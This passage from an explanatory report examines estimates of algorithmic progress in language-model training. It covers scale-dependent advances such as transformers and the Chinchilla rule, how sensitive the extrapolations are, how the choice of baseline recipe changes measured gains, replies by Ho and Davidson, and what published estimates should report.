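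The other scale-dependent advance was a better division of compute between parameters and text. Kaplan and colleagues' rule makes models grow too quickly as compute increases, and the waste increases with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from the original Chinchilla constants instead of training models. Their formula gives a compute saving by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and 46 at 10²⁵ FLOP. With the constants from the Chinchilla replication, the factor at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would be about 2.3.

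At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for frontier training in 2023, the pieces combine as follows:

| Advance | Factor of compute saved | Share of the gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 352 | 72% |
| Switch to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Innovations treated as scale-independent | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two rows make up the 88 percent that is scale-dependent. The total gain, equivalent to 2.1 times a year, is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain the experiments were meant to explain. Better data, tokenizers and many small, untested ideas may account for the rest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain over the decade at a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware.

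### How far to trust the extrapolation

The transformers in these scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. By the paper's figures, an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2023 transformer. The comparison therefore extrapolates the LSTM trend to about a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

Extrapolating this far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical error of each fitted exponent is at most 0.001, so tuning is a bigger concern. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might have a steeper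 curve than the one measured.

Other work supports the general pattern but does not settle the size of the effect. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, in which layer normalisation, rotary encodings and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5. For advances that need scale, chiefly the transformer itself, Josephson cites gains of 10 to 50 or more. But the tests used only one size of model, and Josephson's team relied partly on published work to decide which advances depend on scale. The gain of 3.5 may also partly reflect saved time, since FlashAttention speeds up training without reducing the number of operations.

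The 88 percent share could even be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute, though they disagree widely about its size. One estimates a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP, and the other a twentyfold saving at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

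Data may behave differently. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the training text helps small runs but eventually hurts large ones. Such an improvement flattens the line, so its compute-equivalent gain shrinks as training runs grow.

There is good evidence that recipes can change the slope, but how much they have changed it at the scale of current models is unknown. The slopes for released models, both within the Llama families and in Mertens and colleagues' data, are still too uncertain to show whether newer recipes have changed them.

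### The rate depends on the reference recipe

When scaling laws have different slopes, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in compute, which grows every year. Their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

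Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The advantage over an LSTM grows as C^0.39, so raising compute about 3.5-fold a year is enough to produce the 63 percent rate, even if nothing new is invented after the first year. An analyst who uses a fixed, old recipe as the reference will therefore keep measuring progress for as long as training runs keep growing, but would be wrong to expect that progress to continue if the runs stopped growing.

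The index has the same problem. Suppose an old recipe has a slope of 0.15 and a new one a slope of 0.20, and the new recipe is 0.20 units better at the old level of compute. Compute then grows 4.5-fold as the developer switches recipes. Capability rises by 0.50 in total, but the split depends on which change the analyst counts first:

| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to the recipe | Compute-equivalent gain |
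|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then the recipe | 0.23 (45%) | 0.28 | 6.3, at the new level of compute |
| Recipe first, then compute | 0.30 (60%) | 0.20 | 3.8, at the old level of compute |

The 0.075 units that move between compute and the residual are the product of the difference in slopes and the growth of log compute, so they would be zero if either the slope or compute had stayed the same. Counting them as algorithmic progress is defensible when describing past growth, but a forecast that assumes constant compute has to leave them out.

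### When algorithms are not extra compute

Scale-dependent algorithms break the equality that Cunningham and colleagues assume between capability's elasticity to algorithmic efficiency and its elasticity to training compute. An appendix to their paper gives an extreme example. Let A be the quality of the available algorithms and

Y = min(A, C)·C

While A is smaller than C, capability is A·C, and both elasticities are 1. Once A is larger than C, the training runs are too small to make full use of the algorithms. Capability is then C², so its elasticity to compute is 2 and its elasticity to algorithms is 0. A perfect scaling study would find the compute elasticity of 2, but an analyst who assumed the two elasticities were equal would wrongly conclude that the elasticity to algorithms was also 2.

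The usual growth accounting also fails here. Suppose A stays at 100 while compute grows from 10 to 50. Capability rises from 100 to 2,500, a factor of 25. An analyst who assumes Y = A·C attributes a factor of 5 to compute and the other factor of 5 to better algorithms, although the algorithms have not changed. If compute then stays at 50, even a tenfold increase in A does not raise capability.

Cunningham and colleagues say that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show conclusively that the simple product is wrong. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such small runs. They also suggest that the extreme case may be too pessimistic, because developers may have found algorithms that help most in large runs as a result of expecting to do large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed scale, as academic groups with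 little compute already do. The past mix of discoveries would then be a poor guide to what researchers could find.

### Two replies

In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho accepts that scale dependence matters but doubts that it explains most of the residual, mainly because the extrapolation is so long. He also notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before his early 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. A benefit that appears only when runs get larger can't explain that improvement, but better data could, including synthetic text and the outputs of stronger models. As an example of how much better data can reduce training compute, he cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute.

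If he is right about compute, the decomposition at the start of this section overstates compute's contribution that year. If compute only doubled while capability rose by 0.55, compute's share would be 21 percent and the gain would be about 13.

His best guess for all training, including post-training, is a gain of 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. Estimates can be higher when they measure how much less compute later models need to reach a fixed level of capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports 60× from one way of summarising the trends and 16× from their median, and its final estimate is 20×.

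| Estimate | Gain per year | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1 | none for the yearly rate |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 20 | 2 to 200 |

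These estimates cover different stages of training, periods and reference recipes, so averaging them would be a mistake.

In the second reply, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that growing compute inflates the measured gain, but argues that the inflation is small if AI companies compare each recipe with a recent predecessor. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain appears to be about 3. To estimate the gain for a future with constant compute, the company should instead use the 2026 recipe to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the relevant gain is 2.5.

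Comparing recipes every few months shrinks the disputed part further. In the earlier example with two slopes, it was 0.075 units over a year. Suppose the slope and log compute both rise steadily, and the analyst compares recipes every quarter. Each comparison then covers a quarter of the change in slope and a quarter of the growth in compute, so the disputed part is a sixteenth as large. The four quarters add up to 0.019 units, a quarter of the original figure. The continuing advantage of transformers over LSTMs also no longer enters the calculation, because both recipes in each comparison are transformers.

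This answer works well for a company that has its own scaling curves, but less well for public estimates, which compare models released years apart by different developers. Davidson is also guessing about how companies measure their progress. Even with frequent comparisons, we can't tell whether researchers would have found the same algorithms without larger runs. Forethought argues that scale makes such algorithms easier to notice, because even a crude implementation will stand out if its advantage is large enough.

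The disagreement affects forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates whether AI research could accelerate itself with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. AI research accelerates itself in 49 percent of the simulations, but in 0 percent of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

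### What a published estimate should report

Other people need six pieces of information to use a compute elasticity or a residual calculated from one. The right-hand column gives them for Ho and colleagues' slope of 0.168 and the gain of 6 a year that follows from it.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute range | The smallest and largest training runs behind the slope | About 4 × 10²² to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
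| Recipe | Which models share a recipe, and what varies between them | Three Llama families, which vary mainly in parameters |
| Units | The measure of capability, its version and its scale | Original index, with WinoGrande at difficulty 0 and slope 1 |
| Domain | The tasks behind the score | 38 benchmarks, probably weighted towards mathematics and reasoning |
| Inference budget | The compute or tokens allowed per task | Not uniform: some models ran with high reasoning effort |
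| Interval | The uncertainty in the slope and in the result | Slopes of 0.12 to 0.20; gains of 1 to 50 a year |

For a compute-equivalent gain, the recipe entry should also name the reference recipe and the amount of compute the comparison applies to. A developer can do better by reporting the gain twice, once at the old recipe's compute and once at the new one's. If the two figures agree, the new recipe has shifted the line without tilting it over that range; otherwise, their ratio gives the change in slope. Davidson asks AI companies for this kind of data, as do Cunningham and colleagues. Providing it would require only one extra training run, no larger than one the company has already done.
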